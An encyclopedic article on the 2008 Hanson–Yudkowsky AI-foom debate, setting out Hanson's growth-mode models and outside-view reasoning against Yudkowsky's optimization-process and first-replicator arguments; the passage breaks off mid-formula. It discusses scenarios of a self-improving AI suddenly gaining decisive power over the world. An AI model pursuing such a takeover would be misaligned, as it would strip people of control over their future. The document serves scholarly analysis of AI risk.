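# The rival historical comparisons in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on an intelligence explosion

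## The debate and the question it turned on

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, also called the AI-foom debate, was a public argument about how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive and who would hold power afterward. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky conducted most of it in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. The moderator of one of his talks introduced him as a pioneer of prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, and said he had spent nine years researching artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext at Lockheed and NASA. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a cofounder of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

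Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow if an AI could improve its own ability to improve. "Foom" and "hard takeoff" refer to the sudden, local version, in which a single system outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky took that prospect very seriously, while Hanson thought it very unlikely. Nobody had built such a machine, so each man looked for past events of comparable size. Hanson chose farming, industry and earlier jumps in growth. Yudkowsky chose the first molecule that copied itself and the step from chimpanzees to humans, but he denied that any past event could yield a numerical forecast.

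### From blog posts to book

Hanson began in June 2008 with the article *Economics of the Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He expected a break with the past more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and said human-level machine intelligence could cause it. On 20 June he published a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, which contains the core of his historical argument. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with a hurried first statement of his views.

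The main series opened on 12 November 2008 with a thought experiment. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to keep improving its own tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. Posts followed almost daily into December, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

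MIRI's book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the main series, a transcript of the live debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky's comments on each other's posts, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. It quotes Hanson's two pieces of June 2008 but does not reprint them. Econlib (2013), an economics site, announced the free e-book that September, and Haggstrom (2013) gave its length as 730 pages. The chapters are not in strict date order. Yudkowsky's June statement is chapter 11, after posts from November, and chapter 10 is dated 10 November although Hanson quotes his own post from 18 November in it.

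### What both men accepted

The idea Hanson and Yudkowsky debated came from the mathematician Irving John Good, who put it forward in 1965 in a paper that appeared as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good reasoned that if a machine could far surpass every human intellectual activity, it would also surpass humans at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea, Yudkowsky corrected him and pointed to Good. Yudkowsky later opened his 2013 technical report with Good's paragraph.

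Hanson set out the common ground on 18 November 2008 in a post called "Setting the Stage", chapter 6 of the book. He thought that he and Yudkowsky agreed on seven things:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and people should think about it now.
2. There are two feasible routes to it. Programmers could write it directly, using a few large insights and many small ones, or they could emulate real human brains.
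3. It will probably appear within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not point strongly to the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is wiser to ignore them than to believe the reverse of what they say.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy.
6. Long-term historical trends suggest something about the future, but not strongly.
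7. Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligences "friendly", meaning safe and well disposed toward humanity.

Hanson wrote the list and introduced it with the word "seem", but the only correction from Yudkowsky that the book prints beneath it concerns the credit due to Good. Two of the items matter a good deal for the dispute over history. Hanson was about to base his argument on past growth, yet he had already granted that such trends are weak evidence and that a good theory can beat a trend line. So the two men were arguing about how much weight each kind of reasoning deserved in this instance.

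Hanson and Yudkowsky both considered superintelligence plausible, but even that could seem contentious to outsiders. A writer at Econlib was surprised that Hanson accepted it, but agreed with him that superintelligence, if it came at all, would be gradual and decentralized.

### Two routes, and odds of 1% and 10%

Their first disagreement, which Hanson called modest, was over which of the two routes would succeed first. Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy. Hanson would count an emulation as a success if one could talk to it and it was clearly sane and cooperative. Nobody would need a theory of intelligence to make one, since the scan would copy whatever makes the original brain work.

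Hanson expected emulation to come first because he took the evidence on both routes at face value. Progress in writing AI directly had been slow, and most of the older researchers in the field thought success was many decades away. But reasonable projections of the trends behind emulation put it two to six decades away, between 2028 and 2068. Yudkowsky thought directly coded AI would come first.

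The choice of route affects what kind of transition one pictures. In *Robot Econ Primer*, another of his blog posts, Hanson observes that an almost-finished emulation is probably not much use, so emulations could bring on a robot economy quite abruptly. But he did not expect this to favour one team. In chapter 15 he describes dozens of groups entering the race once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and he finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Yudkowsky pictured a small group of programmers who reach some new insights, go down into their basement and write a program that can rewrite itself. He liked to call this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted taking from someone else.

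Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI in a basement would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, to get from Hanson's figure to even 10%, someone would need evidence at least eleven times as likely if such a change were coming as if it were not.

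Hanson said at Jane Street that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right about the scenario, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. But he worried that if enough people overrated this scenario, they would neglect others that he thought more probable. The dispute over a small probability therefore mattered in practice, which may be why both men kept returning to it for years.

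Hanson attributed the gap to the concepts each man relied on. He said that he usually applied standard methods to unusual topics, and here he used those of economists who study growth. In his view, Yudkowsky was using concepts he had developed himself, which few other analysts had adopted or tried on a range of cases.

### Inside views and outside views

Hanson's second reason for preferring the record of the past came from psychology. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) distinguished two ways of making a forecast. A person who takes the *inside view* considers the plan for the case at hand and the obstacles to it, and constructs scenarios of how things will go. A person who takes the *outside view* ignores those details and looks at the statistics of a *reference class*, a class of cases chosen because they resemble the present one in relevant respects. According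 to Kahneman and Lovallo, the inside view produces overly optimistic forecasts because it ties them to plans and scenarios.

Their best-known illustration is an embarrassing experience of Daniel Kahneman's. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked each member to write down how long the team would take to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had started from nothing and say how much longer they had needed from the same stage.

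After a long silence, the expert replied that about 40% of the teams he could think of had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He could not name anything that made Kahneman's team better than the others, and he thought it was slightly below average in resources and potential. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces his reply with the rest of the passage.

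The two forecasts do not overlap. The fastest team the expert could remember had taken seven years (84 months), nearly three times as long as the most pessimistic member of Kahneman's team expected. The inside estimates also left out the possibility of never finishing, which had happened in two cases out of five. Kahneman and Lovallo round this up to "an even chance of failure". The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years (96 months) later, more than three times the longest estimate.

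The expert already knew all of this when he wrote down his own estimate, yet Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that it was as optimistic as the others. Until he was asked about other teams, he had not connected what he knew about them with the forecast for his own. Kahneman also explains that the plan misled the team because they had extrapolated from the chapters already written, which were the easier ones, at a time when enthusiasm was at its height, and because no one could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay the work. Other teams had met troubles of their own, and their finishing times already included the resulting delays.

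Kahneman calls the accuracy of the curriculum forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. A forecaster using the method takes a *baseline prediction* from the record of similar cases, the guess one would make knowing only the category, and then adjusts it for what is special about the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, you guess the average height of women there; if you learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team, you guess higher. Kahneman says the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". Choosing one was easy for the curriculum, since the expert knew of quite a few teams doing the same job. There was no such supply of cases for the arrival of machine intelligence, and Yudkowsky came to doubt that the method applied at all.

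### How fast, and how unequal

Hanson opened *Outside View of Singularity* with Kahneman and Lovallo's definitions of the inside and outside views. He then complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a coming singularity took the inside view, imagining in detail how it might happen and forgetting how fast errors accumulate in that kind of reasoning. He proposed to see how far he could get with the outside view.

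He used it to answer two separate questions. The first was how fast the next transition would be. From the record of earlier jumps in growth, he concluded that it would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. The second was how much those who begin a new era of growth gain relative to everyone else, which he called *transition inequality*. He expected only a moderate amount, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

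Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very rapid change, and they disagreed more sharply about whether it would happen in one place than about its speed. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every month, which would grow about four thousandfold in a year, but he denied that the growth would belong to one machine or one team. Yudkowsky wrote on 11 December 2008 that his core argument would still hold if the explosion took two years instead of a week.

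The two questions are related. At Jane Street an audience member asked whether an AI was more likely to pull ahead by itself if machines went quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Yudkowsky agreed that it was. Hanson agreed too, provided that everything else kept its former pace, because a fast project gains no special lead if the whole world speeds up with it. He pointed out that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

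The motion at Jane Street concerned only inequality. It was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty fewer people taking a side. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that his win probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

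The votes are even weaker evidence about the odds of 1% and 10%. A listener could think a takeover by one AI very unlikely and still vote for the motion, which required only that the pioneers of machine intelligence do much better than the pioneers of farming and industry had. To judge the motion, a listener needed some idea of how much those earlier pioneers had gained.

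## Hanson's comparison with farming, industry and earlier growth transitions

By the time of the debate, Hanson had been comparing eras of economic growth for ten years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message he posted online that June, described the history of the world economy as a sequence of *growth modes*, periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady interval. In the current mode, output doubled every 15 years. If history was a guide, he wrote, the economy might move within about 50 years to a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years. His 2008 argument developed this idea, with considerably different numbers.

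### Why growth is usually steady

Hanson described two million years of history with three or four growth rates. His justification in IEEE Spectrum starts from diminishing returns. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the whole only slightly. Small gains across many parts add up to smooth progress, which should be smoother in systems with more parts. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made. Hanson pointed to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1950 to 2003, when growth stayed fairly steady despite enormous technical change and no single technology affected it much.

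On this view, fire, writing, computers and plastics were all ordinary innovations, because none of them changed the economy's basic growth rate. In the UberTool post, which opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson counted no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools that had substantially altered world growth.

By Hanson's figures, about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people over roughly 2 million years of hunting and gathering. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Under industry, world output doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming populations had.

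### Fitting the modes to the data

In the working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson tested whether a formula with so few parts could reproduce the whole record. He needed a series for *world product*, the value of everything people produce. Nobody measured it before modern times, but most people then lived close to subsistence, so population is a rough guide to output. The economic historian Brad De Long had used this link to estimate early world product from population estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series with newer ones from genetics, which gave him 54 data points reaching back to 2 million BC.

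His simpler model is a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + A₃·2^(t/D₃) + A₄·2^(t/D₄)

W is world product at time t. Each term stands for one growth mode, with a starting size A and a doubling time D. The slowest term is the largest at first because the others start tiny. A faster term can grow for a long time without visibly affecting the total, then overtake the slower one and determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson chose the values of A and D that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. Using logarithms gives a 10% error the same weight in 5000 BC as in 2000, even though the later economy is vastly larger.

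Four terms fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%. For comparison, Hanson fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth accelerates continuously until it reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case 2004. The hyperbola's average error was 10%.

One of the four terms bothered him. It had a doubling time of 58 years and matched no recognizable era, and it seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. So he tried a second formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

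C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. In general, the growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, with weights proportional to xᵃ and yᵃ. If a is large, nearly all the weight shifts to the new mode soon after it overtakes the old one, so the transition is sharp. If a is close to zero, the weight shifts slowly.

Three terms were now enough, with an average error of 1.7%. The power a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson read the first number as a sign that farming replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. But industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

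The table gives both fits from Hanson's May 2000 revision. In the speed-up column, each mode's figure is the previous mode's doubling time divided by its own.

| Fit | Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mode | Brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Sum of exponentials | Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 | 8.7 |
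| Sum of exponentials | Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 | 7.5 |
| Sum of exponentials | Unnamed | 1730 | 58 years | 15 | 3.2 |
| Sum of exponentials | Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4 | more than 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 | more than 9.2 |

In the last row, 6.3 years is the doubling time the world economy would reach if the transition to industry ran to its end. The CES fit has a very low value of a, which makes that transition long. In 2000 the world was still in the middle of it, and the industrial term carried a little under half of the weight. This is also why the row gives a date of 2020, although industry was plainly well established before then. For 2000, the fitted values give a doubling time of about 14 years, close to the observed figure of about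 15.

### Animal brains and early humans

Hunting, farming and industry give only two transitions between growth modes, which is very little to extrapolate from. The growth of animal brains adds a third. Fossils suggested that over the last 550 million years the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, while brain volume divided by the 2/3 power of body volume doubled about every 50 million. Hanson combined the two rates. Adding 1/50 and two-thirds of 1/70 gives about 0.0295 doublings per million years, so the largest brain doubled roughly every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all.

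Hanson counted the growth of animal brains as an era because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Before early humans spread, he thought, brain growth was the growth that mattered. *Outside View of Singularity* therefore lists four "singularities": animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In IEEE Spectrum he also suggested an earlier era, defined by the growth of the universe from shortly after the big bang, but he said that identifying either prehuman era was very speculative.

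Hanson said in the paper that brain size and output are not directly comparable. Including brain size greatly changes when he expected the next era to start. It has little effect on how fast he expected growth to be in that era, because the speed-up from brains to hunting, a factor of about 150, falls between the other two speed-ups in the CES fit.

### How fast the next era would be

Hanson forecast the next doubling time by assuming that growth would speed up by about as much as it had before. In IEEE Spectrum, he gave the earlier speed-ups as 60-fold to 250-fold. Dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives 22 days, but Hanson gave "a week to a month" in both the article and *Outside View of Singularity*.

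The paper's 6.3 years comes closer to his range:

| Industrial doubling time | Divided by 60 | Divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | 22 days |
| 6.3 years | 38 days | 9 days |

Hanson probably had the CES fit in mind, although the article mentions only the 15-year doubling time. Even then, the 38 days mixes two sources, because it divides the fit's 6.3-year doubling time for industry by 60, a factor that comes from dividing 900 years by 15. If industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, its speed-up over farming is about 144. Using only the speed-ups from the CES fit, Hanson got doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

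The result depends a good deal on the figures chosen. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold. But an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by less than 5% a year, so any of these rates would be unlike anything in living memory.

The choice of formula adds a larger uncertainty. The sum of exponentials includes two small speed-ups, 15 and 4, and Hanson's four estimates from that fit were 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The longest is about ninety times the longest from the CES fit, though the two formulas match the past almost equally well. Hanson preferred the CES version and remarked that it suggested "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but that precision comes from three speed-ups that happen to be similar.

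Hanson's wording became more cautious as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he thought the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. He changed this to "could see" in the later text, quoted in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*. In the abstract of December 2000, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode. He also wrote on his blog that the printed opening of his magazine article was a bit too bold. He quoted his last draft, in which the coming break "may" happen and would be "just as dramatic" as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, not more so.

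### Why he thought another transition was near

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition from a different pattern, the number of times the economy doubled before each earlier one. According to IEEE Spectrum, it doubled nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and it had already doubled ten times under industry. If the number is similar in every era, the next transition is overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition should come by around 2075.

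The simplest explanation Hanson could offer for why the number of doublings should be similar was scale. A new mode might not work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or a larger economy might make more attempts, and so have more chances to find a new mode. Under either explanation, a transition would tend to come when the economy reached a certain size, regardless of the date.

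Hanson's dates for the next transition vary widely with the method. Matching the doublings of world product in the CES fit gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper, or 2072 when based on brain size. Counting the doublings of each term while it dominates gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum of exponentials gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast that world product would grow by a factor of 35 over the twentieth century, and the actual factor was 37. The CES model, which he preferred, forecast a factor of only 22. It put the switch to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020, though its industrial doubling time was within a tenth of a year of the later estimate. Hanson concluded that his timing estimates seem less reliable than his growth-rate estimates. His claim that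 another transition is overdue depends on timing, so it is one of the weaker parts of his case.

The growth record does not indicate what would set off the next transition, so Hanson used ordinary economics to look for something that could affect the whole economy at once. He argued that radical nanotechnology would not be enough, because at best it would cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would have a far larger effect. Manufacturers could make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children, and Hanson thought this alone could easily double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a machine worker would also fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would put more resources into improving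 computers.

Hanson's forecast would hold even if machines never became smarter than people. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote that the next transition "would change the growth rate rather than capabilities directly", and in the magazine he said that having computers able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans seemed sufficient. An intelligence explosion, as Good described it, also needs machines that design better machines.

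### A transition of a few years at most

Summaries of the debate often describe Hanson as a gradualist. The blogger Scott Alexander's summary does, and a writer at Econlib also took him to expect a gradual arrival. This reading is understandable. Farming took millennia to spread and industry took centuries, so comparing machine intelligence with them seems to imply a slow change. Hanson also argued against a sudden takeover.

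Hanson expected the next transition to take "a few years at most". In IEEE Spectrum he observed that each earlier transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The farming revolution took a few millennia, while the hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years. The industrial revolution took a few centuries, while the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. Today's economy doubles in 15 years. If "a few centuries" means 300 years, the industrial revolution took about a third of the farming economy's doubling time, and a third of 15 years is five years. Hanson gave the same figure in a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, which described a change "within five years" to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

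The CES formula gives a similar result. With a = 0.094, the industrial term takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90% of the weight. If a stays the same but the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, the same shift takes about three years. Even a transition as smooth as the industrial revolution would therefore be very abrupt in calendar time. In the magazine, Hanson wrote that within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, the economy would be doubling annually, and that in two more years it might grow a million-fold. A transition as sharp as the one to farming would be even faster.

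In *Testing My Growth Model*, however, Hanson treated the two past transitions as about equally smooth. His model predicted smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly the full speed of farming about 5,000 years ago, without the revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists had placed around 50,000 years ago. He welcomed new evidence that stone-tipped spears were 200,000 years older than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan held artifacts typical of much later sites. Such a gradual transition fits poorly with the sharp switch to farming in his own CES fit. He admitted in the same post that the data on the early eras were "pretty poor".

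Even Hanson's smoother scenario might well count as fast, rather than gradual, under a definition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano later proposed. According to AI Impacts, Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first doubling within one year. Hanson's scenario goes from ordinary growth to annual doubling in about three years, which leaves little room for a complete four-year doubling first.

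What Hanson did expect to be spread out was the gain, and "gradual" is a poor word for that, because it describes a pace.

### Why he trusted the comparison, and how far

In chapter 8 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson uses the example of a hammer to explain how things as different as farming and a thinking machine can be compared. An *abstraction*, in his sense, is a choice of which details to keep, and a good one suits the purpose at hand. You need a hammer's volume and mass to work out how hard it is to carry around in a tool kit, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A hammer may therefore resemble a mask as a wall decoration but not at all as something to carry.

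Hanson wanted to predict a sudden speed-up. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a mostly autonomous system, with capacity that depends mainly on its knowledge, growing faster because a feedback channel has widened. Growth economists had studied such systems for decades. He said that thousands of researchers had vetted their concepts, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar in those terms. He denied that they were "just some arbitrary list of prior events".

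Economists had tested their ideas about innovation and growth on many ordinary economies, which is a good reason to trust the concepts but a weaker one to trust Hanson's series of growth modes. He constructed the series himself, and wrote in the paper that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled long-term history in that way before. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

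Hanson himself claimed little more than that. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that people would be fools to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that ignoring the patterns also seemed pretty foolish to him. He added in the paper that if the forecast sounded too fantastic to take seriously, similar forecasts would have sounded just as fantastic before farming and before industry.

On 18 November 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of the series ending or changing its pattern at about 1/4 to 1/2, so either outcome would be a surprise of one or two bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1/4 carries two.

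On the same day, Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI at less than 1%. This fits his confidence in the growth series only if he thought such a takeover very unlikely even if the series broke. If every such takeover would count as a break, its probability given a break must be less than 4% if a break has a probability of 1/4, and less than 2% if a break has a probability of 1/2. His confidence in the growth record was too modest to produce numbers that low, so his estimate must rest mostly on his separate argument about how widely the gains would spread.

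## Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution and the origin of replication

Hanson measured history by population and economic output, while Yudkowsky cared more about how good designs come to exist. The only past event Yudkowsky would compare in size to the arrival of a self-improving AI was the appearance of the first self-replicating molecule. He explained why in a series of posts that make up much of the first half of his and Hanson's book.

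### Optimization processes

Yudkowsky uses *optimization process* to mean a process that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. His example is a car. If you jumbled its atoms at random, you would almost certainly not get even a cart with wheels. Nearly every arrangement of those atoms is useless for travel, so whatever produced the car must have had some way of finding one of the few useful ones. A process is more powerful if it can find a smaller set of good designs in a larger space.

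Yudkowsky measures optimization power in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possibilities that are good enough. Finding something with forty bits of optimization by random sampling would take an average of 2⁴⁰ tries, or about 1.1 trillion. For a thousand bits, the number of tries has just over 300 digits, and he would not expect to find such a thing by luck anywhere in the universe.

Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes. Natural selection produces organisms that are good at reproducing, while people design things to satisfy a much more complicated set of wants. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2002 he still saw a dichotomy between blind natural selection and the foresight of intelligent beings. He later decided he had been a fool, and he dates the change to when he understood optimization as a general idea. That idea let him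 compare evolution, human engineers and a future AI on one scale, much as doubling times let Hanson compare hunters, farmers and factory owners.

### The first replicator

According to Yudkowsky in chapter 7, not much happened for the first nine billion years after the Big Bang. Some stars burned longer or brighter than others, but they did not pass these qualities on, so the odds of each kind of star forming stayed much the same. How common any kind of thing was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Hanson thought life had probably begun before the Earth existed, which would shorten the nine billion years, but he did not otherwise dispute this history.

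Then a pattern formed that made copies of itself. It may have been a strand of RNA a few dozen bases long or a catalytic hypercycle, and Yudkowsky's argument works with either. In a catalytic hypercycle, each chemical in a group helps another to form, in a closed loop.

Yudkowsky used made-up numbers to illustrate the effect of copying. If the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of forming by accident and then made ten billion (10¹⁰) copies of itself, the probability of finding its pattern in a random inspection of things across all planets with tidal pools would rise to 10⁻²⁰. The pattern's improbability would fall from about 100 bits to about 66.

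Yudkowsky thought that the mistakes in the copies mattered vastly more than the number of copies. A few faulty copies replicated better than the original, so they became common. Their own faulty copies then introduced further variations on these successful patterns. Each round of search therefore started from the best patterns found so far, which had never happened among stars.

This is why he says that search matters rather than quantity. A single mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator, but no search was taking place in it. Yudkowsky also imagined a small device that could measure how well any pattern would replicate and then examine patterns similar to the best ones. It would find the same designs as evolution without filling a tidal pool with copies. Natural selection needs raw material because it can test a pattern only by letting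 it reproduce, but Yudkowsky regards the amount of material as merely a measure of a pattern's success.

In another of his thought experiments, the early replicators have grown to a few tons, and someone replaces them all with a few dozen cells from the distant future, such as algae, bacteria or a roundworm with 302 neurons. Anyone who judged progress by total biomass, as Hanson judged it by population and output, would see a catastrophe, because the mass of life falls almost to nothing, even though evolution has jumped ahead by billions of years. Yudkowsky says the mass would recover in "a handful of easy doublings". This is optimistic, since a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and a few dozen of them would need more than fifty doublings to reach a few tons. But well-fed bacteria can double in less than an hour, so the recovery could take only days.

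Yudkowsky called this post "The First World Takeover" because everything alive today descends from the first replicating molecule, while the mountains around it left no descendants. He used the title even though rock still outweighs life on Earth and few copies of the original molecule are likely to survive. The later history of the planet, and perhaps of distant stars, depended on what happened to a few atoms in one place. No other replicators existed to trade with the molecule or share its improvements.

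Nobody could have foreseen this by extending earlier trends. Yudkowsky said that he himself might have expected the replicator to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop. But he thought someone could have foreseen it in principle by studying the parts. The atoms behaved as atoms always had, and some patterns had always made others more likely, as stars made planets more likely. An observer could have noticed that one pattern now made itself more likely.

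A commenter on *The First World Takeover* took Yudkowsky to be arguing that, if the origin of life is any guide, some hidden local event will make practically every feature of the present world irrelevant. The commenter saw a crucial problem with this argument as an attack on Hanson. The argument would also have been awkward for Yudkowsky, who wanted to make predictions of his own. He needed a narrower lesson from the story, that a trend can fail when the process behind it changes, so a forecaster should study the process.

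### The object level and the meta level

Yudkowsky distinguishes the *object level*, the designs that an optimization process produces, from the *meta level*, the structure of the process itself. For example, a cat belongs to the object level and natural selection to the meta level. The cat is immensely more complicated than natural selection, which Yudkowsky sums up as "mutate, recombine, reproduce". He does not find this surprising, because natural selection began by accident, while the cat is the result of billions of years of selection.

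A cat's brain also does some optimizing, since the cat learns during its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Other animals build impressive things within a very narrow range. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. Humans were the first animals to design a wide range of things and, through language and writing, to accumulate what they learned. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. Yudkowsky therefore counted the human brain as the second great change in optimization, and he later defended this by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

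Evolution's products improved while the process that optimized them stayed almost the same, both before and after humans appeared. A new adaptation can make further adaptations possible, so organisms may improve faster and faster, but the cycle of mutation and selection goes on as before. Yudkowsky compares this cycle to a jumper who keeps leaping to better islands but never gets better legs, and to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in other programs without changing itself. He calls such a meta level *protected*.

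Natural selection has occasionally produced something that changed how natural selection works. Yudkowsky's clearest example is sex, which added the mixing of two parents' genes to the older cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. He expected this to speed up evolution and to let a species maintain more genetic information despite harmful mutations. He also listed cells and DNA. He said a programmer would think of these ideas in the first ten minutes of considering how to organize a system. But because natural selection started out so inefficient, he thought these few improvements were enough to begin new epochs in the history of life. Hanson went on to test this claim against the historical record.

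Yudkowsky does not separate the two levels very sharply. He said it was a matter of taste whether cells had changed the meta level, since they left the basic cycle more or less alone, and he joked, when discussing DNA, that his abstractions were already breaking down. He also allowed that farming might have affected the meta level, because it supported many more people to do the thinking. His list moves closer to Hanson's with each innovation he counts as a meta-level change.

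In human history, the protected level is the brain. People use scientific discoveries to make more discoveries, but they do so with the same major brain structures as the first farmers. Science and writing also give people better ways of thinking, and Yudkowsky considers them powerful enough to shape history, but they affect the brain only shallowly. The discoverer of Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rebuild his own mind to follow it. No training available in 2008 could turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein.

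### Cascades, cycles and insight

Progress can jump even if the meta level never changes. To explain how, Yudkowsky breaks the speed of an optimization process into three parts. The *optimization slope* is the number and size of the good improvements close to the current design. *Optimization resources* are what the process can use to search, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population. *Optimization efficiency* is how much useful search the process gets from those resources.

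Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of natural selection might rise with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit. If so, a population that grew from ten thousand to a million would evolve only one and a half times as fast. He had not worked out the mathematics, and he suggested that someone could test the idea in a laboratory. His guess helps explain why a hundredfold increase in population impressed him less than it impressed Hanson.

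A *cascade* happens when one improvement leads to another. Yudkowsky's historical example is farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that supported specialists. He doubted that a hundred times as many people would do a hundred times as much useful thinking, so he thought farming mattered because of what it led to. During a cascade, history can seem to leap forward although the pressure behind it is steady, an effect he called "falling up the stairs."

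In a *cycle*, the output of a process becomes its input, and the same step repeats. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a football stadium in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The key number is *k*, the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another.

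If k is below 1, every chain of splitting atoms eventually dies out. Each neutron that starts a chain leads on average to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

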